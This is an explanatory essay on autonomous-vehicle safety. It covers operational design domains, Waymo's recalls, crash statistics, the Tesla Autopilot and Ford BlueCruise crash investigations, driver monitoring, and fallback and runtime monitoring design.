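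The essay on edge cases gives another reason to expect a heavy tail, which is that familiar objects can form a surprising scene. A pedestrian may rest a hand on the pole of a stop sign, or a road worker may hold a stop sign on a pole. Both scenes contain a person, a pole and a sign, but in the first a car should stop and then go, while in the second it has to wait until the worker turns the sign round. An ODD could list all three objects and still not distinguish the scenes. For a similar reason, Koopman and Widen object to safety standards that focus on reducing the risk from specifically identified hazards, an approach poorly suited to an open world.

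One objection is that the calculation assumes each fix removes only one kind of surprise, whereas a car that learns to avoid one fallen ladder will probably avoid others. Suppose the 100,000 kinds fall into 1,000 families of 100, and one fix deals with a whole family. A billion miles of testing then removes about 63 per cent of the risk, and the vehicle goes 2.7 million miles between surprises. These numbers support both points in *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018), which accepts that generalising from road data to classes of unusual situations will help but doubts that it will be enough.

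Developers can also search for rare failures. Mobileye's *Diagnosing the long tail* (2026) presents the company's tools for finding such failures systematically and turning them into targeted training. DNV's *Why rare failures matter for the assurance of embodied AI* argues for the same approach to testing. Random tests of one car following another consist almost entirely of uneventful driving, so testers should concentrate on the combinations of speed and distance where sudden braking causes a crash, and still estimate how often those combinations occur. This is much more efficient than driving a billion miles, but it works best where engineers already know which quantities to vary. For example, a search over speeds and distances would not find a pupil with a stop sign printed on a backpack.

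Finding a failure doesn't guarantee that developers can fix it either. Koopman thinks retraining may be especially unreliable in end-to-end systems, where one large network does most of the processing from sensor input to steering, but he calls this speculation.

Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, would rely less on knowing the rare conditions. They consider it infeasible to show that a learned component is free of faults, so they put simpler systems around it as guards. The shuttle could have a laser scanner that keeps it a metre away from anything that isn't on its map. The scanner would have saved the contractor's arm even if nobody had thought about kneeling. It would also stop the shuttle for a drifting carrier bag, and stopping like that on a public road is itself a hazard. Bloomfield and Rushby acknowledge that guards for a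 self-driving car often need machine learning to perceive the traffic, which brings back some of the original problem.

*Can We Make Machine Learning Safe for Safety-Critical Systems?* (Dietterich, 2025) treats design as never finished, with operators looking for anomalies and near misses and continuing to adapt the system. Koopman similarly wants engineers to act on the first sign of a problem, and agrees that developers don't have to catch every rare condition, only enough to make the remaining risk tolerable. The essay describes that goal as "easily a decade away", if they can do it at all. Until then, cars outside highly constrained settings need remote human assistants. In a setting as constrained as the shuttle's 2.4 km of private road, a small team might find most of what can go wrong, so the argument is much stronger against a city-wide ODD than against the shuttle's.

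### Waymo's recalls

Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, has had to report several such gaps to NHTSA. Because Waymo owns its cars, it can carry out a recall by changing their software or restricting where they go, without bringing them back to a garage. Each case may involve the declared scope, how the software recognized what was on the road, or how it prioritized competing dangers.

The school-bus recall happened mostly because Waymo's cars could put clearing the road ahead of waiting for the bus. US drivers have to wait while a school bus flashes its red lights and extends its stop arm. Waymo's cars stopped, or began to stop, and then sometimes drove on too early. According to Waymo's account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the cars had a feature that kept them from obstructing priority vehicles, including school buses. The feature caused no such trouble until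 a software release of 20 August 2025 changed how the cars predicted other road users' intentions. After that, a car waiting for a bus could wrongly determine that it was in the way and move off to clear the road.

School buses are ordinary city traffic, and the cars recognised them well enough to stop. A bad prediction could trigger the behaviour only because clearing the way had priority over staying stopped. Waymo changed this priority in all 3,067 affected cars between 5 and 17 November 2025. The company knew of 12 traffic citations and no collisions.

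The change does not seem to have been enough. On 9 November 2026, NHTSA said it was examining whether the remedy had worked, because most of the recorded incidents happened after it (*US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*, The Straits Times). Waymo says it has made significant improvements and has had no citations since March. Some of the later incidents may also have other causes. *Solving Edge Cases with Remote Assistance* (Koopman, 2026) attributes one in Austin, Texas, on 12 January to a remote assistant who was asked whether the vehicle was a school bus with active signals. The robotaxi and three human drivers passed the bus. Reordering the car's priorities would not prevent a remote assistant from answering wrongly.

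Flooded roads are closer to a problem of scope. On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car reached a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph (64 km/h) limit. It detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and kept going, according to Waymo's account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). The car recognized the hazard but responded wrongly. The software may have only slowed the car because stopping on a fast road is also dangerous, but Waymo does not give that reason.

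The same day, Waymo used weather controls and map changes to exclude more conditions from its cars' "approved scope of operation". The recall, filed in May, covered 3,791 vehicles. Waymo controls where its cars go, so narrowing D also narrowed R, but S did not change. NHTSA therefore asked for an amended report once Waymo had a final remedy. The interim limits also depend on predicting where water will collect. In May, Waymo paused service in Georgia and Texas because its cars were entering flooded streets, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* (2026). This suggests that the first limits were too loose, although the recall concerned only higher-speed roads.

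Waymo attributes the failures behind the June 2026 freeway construction recall to two causes other than an ODD error. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which covers 3,871 vehicles, the cars entered construction zones because they failed to recognise them, because they were "inappropriately prioritizing the avoidance of other freeway hazards", or both.

In Phoenix, one car on 11 April and five on 19 April drove past ramp closure signs that they had not recognised. Road crews had planned these closures in advance, so better information about them could have kept the cars off the ramps even with the same detector. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones that closed a neighbouring lane. Waymo's use of "and/or" makes it unclear how many of the seven had recognised the closure. The repair depends on whether they had, because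 a better detector would not help a car that recognised the cones but treated something else, such as a lorry alongside, as the greater danger.

Even with construction zones outside the ODD, the cars would still have had to recognise unannounced ones. In the original June version of NHTSA's report, Waymo had only outlined its remedy. By July it had improved recognition, changed the priorities and made the cars slow down when they detected they might be in a construction zone. It had also added checks for planned closures and increased remote assistance. Freeway driving began to resume on 25 June.

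The problem came back in the autumn. Between 1 October and 6 November, eight cars entered closed freeway lanes because they failed to recognise closures marked by cones, patrol cars or work vehicles, according to *Taxi không người lái lại mắc 2 lỗi an toàn lớn* (2026), an account of the recall papers in the Vietnamese newspaper Tiền Phong. On 5 November three Waymo cars drove into a construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, and the next day one tried to get round highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic in San Francisco. Waymo narrowed the cars' scope of operation on 6 November, but three more entered closed lanes on 9 November. The scope was therefore at fault as well as recognition, because either the new limits still allowed those stretches of road or nothing kept the cars within the limits.

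California's Department of Motor Vehicles banned Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways on 11 November, calling them an "imminent hazard" (The Straits Times, *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*, 2026). Waymo then also suspended driverless freeway trips elsewhere. To have the ban lifted, Waymo must show that its cars can detect construction zones and emergency vehicles and respond properly, so narrowing the operational design domain will not be enough on its own.

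Waymo filed two recalls on 19 November, each covering 4,488 vehicles. One concerned closed freeway lanes, and Waymo was still working on the remedy, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* (2026). The other recall fits none of the three headings well. In May a Waymo car stopped correctly for a police officer directing traffic by hand. Crossing vehicles then hid the officer from the car's view, and after they passed, the car drove on without a signal from the officer and collided with another vehicle. The car had recognised the command to stop, but its software did not keep applying it while the officer was out of sight. Waymo finished updating the cars to fix this on 6 November.

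### A low average and a specific gap

Waymo's cars nevertheless have far fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers. Waymo reports 0.67 injury crashes per million miles over 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026. The rate for people driving in the same areas is 3.77, so Waymo's rate is 82 per cent lower. It is 95 per cent lower for crashes with serious injuries or deaths, and 93 per cent lower for crashes that injure pedestrians.

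An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety supports this. It covers about 50 million miles from 2021 to 2024 and finds 68 per cent fewer crashes of the kind normally reported to the police than for human drivers. Jacobs, in *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers*, notes that the cars drove mostly on slower city streets, which makes the result look somewhat better, though it is hard to explain so large a difference that way.

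These figures are compatible with every one of the recalls, because an average crash rate weights each condition by how often cars meet it:

average rate = p₁r₁ + p₂r₂ + …

Here p is the share of miles driven in a condition and r is the crash rate in that condition. Suppose one mile in 100,000 runs through a closed freeway lane, and injury crashes are a thousand times as frequent there as on Waymo's average mile. The overall injury crash rate rises from 0.67 to about 0.68, and the cars still have 82 per cent fewer injury crashes than human drivers. A computer driver that never drinks or falls asleep can prevent hundreds of ordinary crashes and still be much worse than a person at interpreting a row of traffic cones.

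Waymo reported no collisions or injuries in the 11 autumn entries into closed lanes, and a crash rate does not count harmless entries, so the closed lanes have added nothing to the crash figures so far. But 11 harmless entries are weak evidence that such entries are safe. If each had an independent 24 per cent chance of a collision, there would still be about a 5 per cent chance of seeing none in 11. The human benchmark also excludes freeways, so it gives no direct comparison for the roads where these entries happened.

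Cars in a fleet can also make the same mistake. On 18 May, seven Waymo cars running the same generation of driving system misread the same kind of closure, which seven human drivers would be unlikely to do on the same day. As the fleet grows, more cars encounter each gap before anyone fixes it.

Koopman has complained that aggregate safety dashboards can serve as publicity that plays down such cases, as Infobae reported in *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026). They can, but the average is still the right figure for deciding whether replacing human drivers on these streets reduces injuries, and on present evidence, replacing them does. The average should not be used to decide whether a car should drive past a road crew at night. Waymo says the comparison is not meant to establish what counts as safe enough, and leaves that judgement to its safety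 case. California's restriction fits both the average and the individual cases, since it takes Waymo's driverless cars off the freeways and leaves them on the city streets where their record is good.

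## Limits on use that the system does not enforce

Waymo can keep its cars off a flooded road because it controls the whole fleet. A company that sells cars to the public gives up most of that control. It can tell buyers where a feature is meant to work, or build the feature to work only there.

The shuttle's makers could also have built the daylight limit into the system, but they left it to the park manager, who then added an evening run. A light sensor connected to the starting circuit would have prevented that run. It would also have kept the shuttle from starting at noon under a dark enough cloud, so the makers had some reason not to install one.

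The evening run was foreseeable misuse, meaning use that the designer did not intend but could have predicted from ordinary human behaviour. The shuttle was available, people wanted to get to their cars, and nothing stopped the manager from sending it.

Designers can use measures stronger than a line in a manual but weaker than a locked starting circuit, such as a screen the user must acknowledge, an alarm, or a cap on speed. Stronger measures depend less on the user's memory and more on whether the system can detect the condition. A car can look up the type of road on a map, but it is harder for it to tell whether visibility is poor, and harder still to tell whether the driver is paying attention.

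### How partial automation affects attention

A Level 2 feature needs a driver who watches the road, just as the shuttle needs daylight. The software has no effect on daylight, but it can make the driver more or less likely to watch.

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates accidents and recommends changes but cannot impose them. NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) reviews research on attention, which suggests that people are bad at watching a machine that nearly always works. Drivers using Level 2 features handle phones and screens more than they do when driving manually, and they look away from the road for longer. In one comparison of systems from the same carmaker, drivers engaged in other activities considerably more with the later generation, which could steer for longer without interruption.

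Part of the reason is that people often miss hazards they don't expect. In a laboratory study where only 1 per cent of road scenes contained a hazard, people given a brief look at each scene missed 57 per cent of the sudden, obvious hazards. A driver whose car has handled the same straight road a hundred times has learned to expect no hazards there, regardless of the manual's instructions.

A simple calculation shows why this matters for design. Let λ be the number of times per mile that the car meets a situation it cannot handle, and q the probability that the driver fails to step in. The crash rate from such situations is then

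λq

Suppose an early version of a driver-assistance feature needs the driver to intervene once every 1,000 miles, and its nervous driver misses one intervention in 1,000. That makes one crash per million miles. An improved version needs intervention a tenth as often, once every 10,000 miles, but its relaxed driver misses one in 50, so the crash rate doubles to two per million miles.

Nobody has good measurements of q, so real features may fall on either side of this. The NTSB cites a study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety that compared Nissan and BMW cars with partial automation to the same or similar cars with only crash-avoidance features, such as automatic emergency braking. Partial automation did not lower the crash rate, and the institute concluded that it is mainly a convenience.

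Designers can also influence q directly. Some systems let the driver steer along with the software, which makes the car less precisely centered in its lane. The driver can feel this and stays more engaged. This works only if the driver has to hold the wheel.

### Three crashes on Autopilot

Tesla's Autopilot combines Traffic-Aware Cruise Control, which manages speed and following distance, with Autosteer, which keeps the car in its lane. Before the 2016 Williston crash, Autopilot had been on for 37 minutes of the trip, during which the car detected the driver turning the steering wheel for a total of 25 seconds. Habib records in *Investigation PE 16-007* that the automatic emergency braking system gave no warning and did not brake, and that the driver did nothing to avoid colliding with a lorry.

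The first causes the NTSB listed were the lorry driver's failure to yield and the car driver's inattention due to overreliance on automation. Overreliance means using an automated system without properly monitoring it, or in situations it was not designed for. The Williston driver did both, and Autopilot's design allowed it.

Almost three years later, a very similar crash happened at Delray Beach, also in Florida. At 6:17 on the morning of 1 March 2019, a lorry pulled out of a farm's driveway and began to cross US Highway 441 in front of a Tesla Model 3 doing 69 mph. The car went under the trailer, which sheared off its roof and killed the driver.

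According to NTSB's *Collision Between Car Operating with Partial Driving Automation and Truck-Tractor Semitrailer*, Tesla's owner's manual described Autopilot as designed for limited-access highways with no cross traffic. The five miles of road around the crash had 34 side roads and driveways, but Autopilot still worked there because the software only needed adequate lane markings. Tesla had not designed the car's collision warning and emergency braking for crossing traffic either, so the driver was the only protection against a lorry pulling out.

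The driver switched on Autosteer 9.9 seconds before the impact, and the car detected no hands on the wheel for the last 7.7 seconds. At 69 mph, the first hands-off alert would have come after about 25 seconds and more than 770 metres of travel, too late to help. If the car had prevented Autosteer from switching on, the driver would at least have been steering, although the lorry would still have pulled out.

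The crash at Mountain View, California, on 23 March 2018 was different because it happened on a freeway. A Tesla Model X was following another car when Autosteer turned it left into the gore, the paved triangle between the main lanes and an exit. Two seconds later, the cruise control no longer detected a car ahead and began to accelerate the Tesla towards its set speed of 75 mph. The Tesla hit the end of a concrete barrier at about 71 mph, and the driver died. An earlier crash had damaged the cushion that should have softened the impact.

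The driver had almost six seconds in which to turn the wheel back, and did not. NTSB's *Collision Between a Sport Utility Vehicle Operating With Partial Driving Automation* (2020) attributes this to distraction, probably by a game on the driver's phone, and to overreliance on Autopilot. (Five days earlier, the operator of an Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, had been streaming a television show.)

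The freeway was the right type of road for Autopilot because it had a central divider and no cross traffic. But Tesla's on-screen instructions also ruled out roads with faded lane markings, and investigators who later drove the route photographed a faded line at the gore. The car may therefore have been outside its intended conditions, though a map of road types would not have revealed this.

The Mountain View crash is better evidence about warnings. The owner's manual contained more than 50 warnings about the limits of Autopilot's features. Before first using Autosteer, the driver had to acknowledge a screen of instructions about paying attention, and the car gave a reminder to hold the wheel each time Autosteer was activated. The crash shows that a driver can receive all these warnings and still play a game while driving. One crash is not enough to measure how well warnings work, because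 drivers who heeded them do not appear in accident reports.

### Does the limit apply if the driver is responsible?

During the Mountain View investigation, Tesla told the NTSB that ODD limits do not apply to Level 2 systems because "the driver determines the acceptable operating environment". In Tesla's view, Autopilot was safe with or without a central divider "as long as the driver remains attentive and ready to take control".

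There is some reason to leave limits on use to the driver. Ordinary cruise control works on any road, and few people would want it disabled on country lanes. A driver using a Level 2 system is responsible for watching the road and can recognise many unsuitable conditions that no map includes.

But Tesla's position is a weak reading of J3016. The standard defines the ODD for any driving automation system, a term that covers Levels 1 to 5. Tesla's manual also listed the kinds of conditions that make up an ODD.

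Tesla's safety argument relied on drivers paying attention. If they always did, q would be close to zero, and how often they had to intervene would hardly matter. But a feature that steers for minutes at a time makes drivers less likely to pay attention.

The NTSB's answer was mostly practical. Unless a system restricts itself to the conditions it was designed for, the risk of misuse remains, and Level 2 cars can already work out where they are and what type of road they are on. Autopilot even treated some roads differently. On a road without a central divider, it limited the car to 5 mph above the detected speed limit, while on a divided road it allowed up to 90 mph. Tesla was thus already using the type of road to set a maximum speed, but not to decide whether Autopilot should switch on. (A divider alone would have been the wrong test at Delray Beach, where the highway had a median with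 gaps for crossing traffic. A map would have shown the gaps.)

After the Williston crash, the NTSB asked Tesla and five other carmakers to build in safeguards that limit the use of their systems to the intended conditions. The NTSB classed the other five carmakers' responses as acceptable, and Tesla did not officially respond. The NTSB also asked NHTSA to find a way to verify such safeguards. NHTSA replied that it had no plans to do so, but would use its powers if it found a trend of safety defects. In the Delray Beach case, the NTSB named Tesla's failure to limit the system and NHTSA's failure to develop a way to verify safeguards as contributing causes.

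### NHTSA's review of 956 crashes

NHTSA did go on to find such a trend. It reviewed 956 crashes, reported up to the end of August 2023, in which somebody had initially alleged that Autopilot was in use. For 446 of them, investigators made a detailed analysis from video, crash recorders and data logs. For the other 510 they relied more on Tesla's written accounts, with video and logs for some. NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) gives the breakdown:

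| Type of crash | Crashes | Fatal crashes |
|---|---|---|
| **Kept in the analysis** | | |
| Front of the Tesla hit something in its path | 211 | 13 |
| Loss of grip, for example on a wet road | 145 | 0 |
| Driver switched off Autosteer by accident | 111 | 0 |
| **Left out** | | |
| Another vehicle at fault | 165 | 4 |
| Too little information | 131 | 4 |
| Unrelated, or Autopilot not fully on | 81 | 7 |
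| Full Self-Driving Beta, a separate Tesla feature | 75 | 1 |
| Other | 37 | 0 |
| **Total** | **956** | **29** |

NHTSA therefore kept 467 of the 956 crashes and excluded 489. Headlines that attribute all 956 crashes, or all 29 fatal ones, to Autopilot are wrong.

The frontal crashes are the most serious group. For 109 of them, investigators could estimate how long before impact an attentive driver could have seen the hazard. The hazard would have been visible for at least five seconds in 59 of these crashes, and for at least ten seconds in 19 of those 59. A car at 70 mph travels about 156 metres in five seconds. In 82 per cent of the 135 incidents with suitable data, the driver either did not brake or braked less than a second before the crash. These drivers had met the engagement requirements of Tesla's monitoring system.

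In the accidental switch-offs, a driver turned the wheel hard enough to cancel Autosteer, but the cruise control stayed on. The car kept its speed and drifted out of its lane while the driver apparently thought it was still steering. Of the 55 such crashes analyzed in detail, 43 happened within five seconds. Autopilot resisted small steering corrections and then switched Autosteer off, which gives drivers who learn this a reason not to touch the wheel. The competing systems NHTSA tested paused their steering and resumed it by themselves.

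The crashes on slippery roads are closest to an ordinary ODD problem. Tesla recommended against using Autopilot in those conditions, and nothing prevented it.

NHTSA's *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024), the summary that closed the investigation on 25 April 2024, concludes that Tesla combined a weak system for keeping drivers engaged with "permissive operating capabilities", which led to foreseeable misuse and avoidable crashes. A driver-assistance feature needs either strict monitoring or tight limits on where it works. NHTSA called Tesla an industry outlier for combining weak monitoring with broad availability, and thought the name "Autopilot" encouraged drivers to trust the feature too much.

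The review does not show whether Autopilot crashes more often than a human driver or a competing system. Tesla's cars mostly report a crash automatically only if an airbag or similar device goes off, and airbags deploy in 18 per cent of the crashes that US police record. Many competitors rely on customers to report crashes. The review also leaves out the times when the driver looked up and avoided a crash, so it cannot be used to estimate q. Hazards are also easier to spot on video when the viewer knows that a crash is coming. This may change how some of the two-second cases should be classified, but it can hardly explain 19 hazards that were visible for ten seconds.

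Tesla filed recall 23V838 on 12 December 2023 for all its models with any version of Autopilot. It accepted that the controls might not be enough to prevent misuse. The remedy aimed to make the warnings more effective and to reduce confusion about which functions were on. NHTSA opened a follow-up, RQ24009, on the day it closed the investigation, to assess whether the remedy worked.

### Two crashes on Ford's mapped roads

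Ford's BlueCruise, also a Level 2 system, had much of what the NTSB wanted from other carmakers. It allows hands-free driving only in "Blue Zones", stretches of limited-access highway that a supplier has mapped in detail. A camera on the steering column follows the driver's eyes and head. If the driver looks away for five seconds, the car gives an alert, then more urgent ones, and eventually brakes to a crawl or a stop.

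Two Ford Mustang Mach-Es using hands-free BlueCruise hit stationary cars within eight days in early 2024 and killed three people. Both crashes happened at night in Blue Zones. Neither the cars nor their drivers braked or steered away.

On 24 February in San Antonio, Texas, the Ford was doing about 75 mph when it hit a Honda that had stopped in the middle lane of Interstate 10. The road was lit and straight, and the Honda would have been in view for about 12 seconds. The Ford's driver was using the central screen for directions to a charging station. The driver spent four of the last five seconds before the crash looking at the screen, in glances of 1.4, 1.6 and 1.0 seconds. After each glance, the driver looked at the road, for 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2 seconds respectively.

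The monitoring software classed the San Antonio driver as attentive because its timer measured only unbroken time looking away, and a forward glance of 0.2 seconds reset it. A driver could therefore look away for 4.8 seconds, glance up for 0.2 and repeat this indefinitely without an alert. At 75 mph, the car covers about 160 metres during each look away. None of the San Antonio driver's glances at the screen exceeded the two seconds that NHTSA's guidelines for in-car devices accept, but together they were dangerous, and the software did not add them up.

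To earn top ratings from the European safety-rating programme Euro NCAP, a car has to react when the driver's glances away from the road add up to 10 seconds out of 30. Only a two-second look at the road resets the count. The NTSB estimates that the San Antonio driver looked away for 14 to 20 of the last 30 seconds before the crash. This estimate is probably a little high, because it includes a long look away that set off an alert 29 seconds before the crash and so must have begun before the 30-second period. The total is still about 10 seconds or more.

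The stricter reset might have mattered more than the total. The driver got another alert 8 seconds before the crash, looked up, and soon looked back at the screen. None of the three glances at the road in the last five seconds would have satisfied a two-second rule.

The monitoring failed differently in Philadelphia. At 3:16 a.m. on 3 March, a Ford hit two cars that had stopped in the left lane of Interstate 95, one apparently broken down and the other there to help, killing both of their drivers. The monitoring software had recorded with high confidence that the Ford driver was looking ahead for all of the last five seconds before the crash. A picture from the camera it used shows the driver's face pointing forward and one hand holding a dark, rectangular object at the top of the steering wheel.

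Investigators put another person in the same position in a similar car, rested a phone on top of the wheel, and asked them to look at it. The software classed the gaze as "front windshield" whether the phone was upright or sideways. The camera pointed at the driver's face from the steering column, so it could not see objects between the top of the wheel and the windscreen. It measured the direction of the driver's eyes, and Ford's software treated that as a sign of attention to the road. The driver was probably using a phone, but this is not certain because nobody could examine it. The test does show that a driver could have used a phone there without an alert.

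### Speed in the work zone

The Philadelphia crash happened in a long-term work zone where the speed limit had dropped from 55 mph to 45. The Ford was traveling at 72 mph, and its map still had the old limit of 55. Roadworks alone did not restrict hands-free driving. A closed or narrowed lane would usually end it, but these lanes were 11 feet wide, still enough for a Blue Zone.

Ford offered a function, Intelligent Adaptive Cruise Control, that reads speed-limit signs and adjusts the car's speed. The signs were clearly visible, and the NTSB thinks the camera should have been able to read them. But BlueCruise worked without this function, and the driver had probably not turned it on, although the car kept no record of whether it was on. The function also let drivers set a speed up to 20 mph above the limit, so even with it on, the Ford could have gone through the work zone at 65 mph.

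The speeds involved show how poorly the parts of the system fitted together:

| Speed | What it applies to |
|---|---|
| 45 mph | Limit in the work zone |
| About 50 mph | Fastest of the main safety-rating tests of emergency braking for a stopped car when Ford built these cars |
| 65 mph | Most that Intelligent Adaptive Cruise Control would have allowed there; above this speed, the cruise control does not slow for stationary vehicles |
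| 72 mph | Speed of the Ford at impact |
| 80 mph | Maximum for hands-free BlueCruise |
| 113 mph | Maximum for BlueCruise with hands on the wheel |

Ford chose the 65 mph cut-off deliberately, because at long range the sensors can mistake a sign or a bridge for a stopped car, and braking hard for no reason on a busy highway is also dangerous. That decision was reasonable for cruise control, but Ford also let drivers take their hands off the wheel between 65 and 80 mph, when the cruise control would not slow for a stationary vehicle. The owner's manual did not mention the cut-off.

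Emergency braking was supposed to be a second layer of protection, but drivers could switch it off until they next started the car. The NTSB objects to this because it removes protection when the driver may be paying less attention. The objection is fair but does not explain these two crashes, in which emergency braking was on and did not activate. Ford told investigators that it would not expect current sensors to detect a stationary car with enough confidence to brake at night and at such speeds. A US rule will require new cars to avoid stopped vehicles at up to 62 mph, including in the dark, but it does not apply to most vehicles until September 2029.

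Speed also mattered for the driver. If an alert driver takes two seconds to react and then brakes as hard as a dry road allows, at about 9.8 m/s², the formula used for the shuttle gives a stopping distance of 117 metres from 72 mph, 101 from 65 and 61 from 45. Driving at 65 mph, as the tolerance permitted, would have shortened the stopping distance by only 16 metres, while keeping to the 45 mph limit would have shortened it by 56. The road gave a clear view of about 160 metres, so in principle the driver could have stopped in time even from 72 mph, but another car had just swerved around the stopped vehicles and may have hidden them until late.

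### Alcohol, distraction and the design

The NTSB estimates that the Philadelphia driver had a blood alcohol level of 0.14 to 0.19 grams per decilitre at the time of the crash, roughly twice the 0.08 at which Pennsylvania presumes impairment. Cannabis may have made the impairment worse. The NTSB found that the probable cause was impairment, distraction (probably by the phone) and overreliance on the automation, and that the speed and Ford's failure to tie speed control to BlueCruise contributed.

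A drunk driver at 72 mph could have caused the same crash in a car with no automation. Alcohol is involved in about 30 per cent of US road deaths. BlueCruise did make it easier to hold a phone at that speed, because it kept the car in its lane. It is impossible to know whether the driver would otherwise have put the phone down or driven just as badly by hand. Ford had not designed the camera system to detect impairment. The NTSB repeated its recommendation that all new cars be able to detect alcohol impairment and limit driving.

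In San Antonio, police saw no sign that the Ford's driver had been drinking. The Honda's driver, who died, had a blood alcohol level about four times the Texas legal limit, which may be why the car was stopped in a traffic lane. The NTSB blames the crash mainly on the Ford driver's distraction and overreliance on the system, and lists the system's inability to respond to a stationary car as a contributing factor.

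The NTSB credits Ford with confining hands-free driving to mapped roads and with monitoring the driver's eyes, which it considers better than only checking for hands on the wheel. Two US rating organisations had also scored BlueCruise well against its competitors. These failures therefore occurred in one of the more careful designs on the market.

The NTSB issued its recommendations on 14 April and asked for replies within 90 days (NTSB, 2026). It asked Ford to make the monitoring in new cars add up short glances and distinguish looking at a phone from looking at the road, and to require emergency braking and sensible speed control whenever BlueCruise is on. It asked NHTSA to require similar monitoring in all new Level 2 cars, and the Department of Transportation to issue guidelines that include maximum speeds based on what the whole system can do. Those guidelines would address the mismatch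 in the table most directly. Since July 2026, the European Union has required all new cars to have systems that warn distracted drivers.

### What a limit on roads can prevent

An enforced road limit would have kept Autopilot off at Williston and Delray Beach. It works immediately, whereas monitoring takes time to detect that a driver has stopped watching, and it doesn't depend on the driver having read the manual. It is also fairly easy to implement, because junctions and driveways stay in the same place and can be mapped. In the earlier calculation, it reduces λ by removing a class of situations that the car cannot handle.

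Restricting the system to a map of suitable roads would not have prevented the Mountain View crash, and such a restriction was already in force in both Ford crashes. A stopped car in a traffic lane is rare on any given night, but it can happen on any highway, so no such map will exclude it. A temporary speed limit can also make the map out of date, and the map does not show the driver's condition.

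Enforcing limits on where a system can be used may even make drivers less careful where it is allowed. If a car refuses hands-free driving on most roads but offers it on one, a driver could reasonably conclude that someone has checked that road. Ford had checked the lanes, the curves and the type of road, but it had not established that the car could stop for anything standing in the road, and it still needed the driver for that.

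Ford's limit applies only to the hands-free mode. With a hand on the wheel, a driver can use BlueCruise on most roads with suitable lane markings, which could include a highway like the one at Delray Beach, with its 34 side roads and driveways.

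## What the system does when it reaches its limits

When a Level 2 feature meets something it cannot handle, an attentive driver can take over. The shuttle has no driver, so its makers have to plan for such situations. If fog settles on the business park, the shuttle must measure it, detect that it is nearing a limit of its ODD, choose a fallback and complete it before it hurts anyone.

The fallback usually ends in what J3016 calls a minimal risk condition, which is a stable, stopped state that reduces the risk of a crash when the trip cannot continue. The vehicle reaches that state through a minimal risk manoeuvre. Both names are slightly too reassuring, because the lowest risk available may still be high.

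*Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* works through such a chain for driverless lorries that must not drive in heavy snow. Engineers have to show that the lorry measures snowfall correctly, that it recognises heavy snow as an exit from its ODD, and that this recognition starts the manoeuvre. The template they begin with in the example omits the last claim, which is easy to miss if one team builds the monitor and another builds the brakes.

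The paper suggests tracking how often the lorry misses heavy snow and how often a triggered manoeuvre ends in a minimal risk condition. Small failure rates at each step add up. If the four steps (measuring, deciding, choosing and completing) each work 99% of the time and fail independently, the whole chain works about 96% of the time.

### A time budget for fog

The shuttle's ODD had no row for fog, so its makers added a limit on visibility and a sensor to measure it. One morning the shuttle enters thin fog at 25 km/h. The detector still works there, but 45 metres further on the fog is too thick for it to recognise people in time, so the shuttle has to stop within those 45 metres.

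| Step | Time | Distance travelled |
|---|---|---|
| The sensor averages its readings | 2.0 s | 13.9 m |
| The software confirms the limit and chooses a fallback | 1.0 s | 6.9 m |
| The shuttle brakes gently to a stop | 4.6 s | 16.1 m |
| **Total** | **7.6 s** | **36.9 m** |

The makers chose gentle braking, at 1.5 metres per second every second, because passengers may be standing. If D is the distance to the thick fog, v the speed and a the deceleration, the latest moment to start braking is

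(D − v²/2a) / v = (45 − 16.1) / 6.94 = 4.2 seconds

after the shuttle enters the fog. Sensing and deciding take three seconds, which leaves 1.2 to spare.

That margin disappears easily. If steam from a kitchen vent keeps stopping the shuttle and the makers respond by averaging the readings over four seconds instead of two, the shuttle will stop almost 6 metres inside the thick fog. Braking at 4 metres per second squared would stop it in time, but could throw a standing passenger to the floor.

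A better solution is for the shuttle to slow to 15 km/h at the first suspicious reading and then take the full five seconds to confirm and decide. It stops after about 29 metres, and a false alarm delays the passengers by only a few seconds.

The choice of fallback also depends on where the shuttle is. If the next lay-by is on the far side of the fog, the shuttle has to stop in its lane. That is probably acceptable on a quiet private road, but a stationary vehicle in fog is a serious hazard on a motorway, so the designers may have to exclude stretches of road with nowhere better to stop.

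Faults need a range of responses too. *From Safety-Driven Redundancy to Value-Driven Architecture* (2026) notes that what a vehicle must still be able to do after a fault depends on whether its designers expect it to keep driving in a limited way or only to reach a stop. A technical review filed with a California regulator by Cruise (2024), General Motors' robotaxi company, includes a five-step scale of responses. After the mildest fault, the car finishes its shift. After a more serious one, it finishes the trip under stricter limits and returns for repair. For still more serious faults, it pulls over, uses a backup system to slow to a stop clear of junctions, or, in the worst case, stops quickly in its lane. The scale is sensible as long as the car diagnoses its own condition correctly.

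### Checking conditions and checking inputs

The visibility sensor is part of an ODD monitor, which compares measurements with declared limits. Its rules are usually simple enough for engineers to verify, but it can only check conditions that someone has written down and found a way to measure. An out-of-distribution monitor instead flags inputs that differ too much from the training data.

Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, built both for a system that finds the runway in camera images as an aircraft lands. The written ODD requires a normal approach path and clear daylight, with no fog or rain. But the image data did not record the weather, so their ODD monitor checks only six numbers that describe the aircraft's position and angle. They then added artificial fog, blur and other disturbances to 2,212 test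 images without changing those six numbers, so the ODD monitor cannot distinguish a foggy approach from a clear one.

The out-of-distribution monitor measures each image's brightness, colour saturation, amount of visible edges, and entropy (how varied the image is). It rejects an image if any of these falls outside the usual range in the training data. Fog that washes out an image can trigger it. A crisp, bright image from a dangerously steep approach may not, but the operational design domain (ODD) monitor detects that case.

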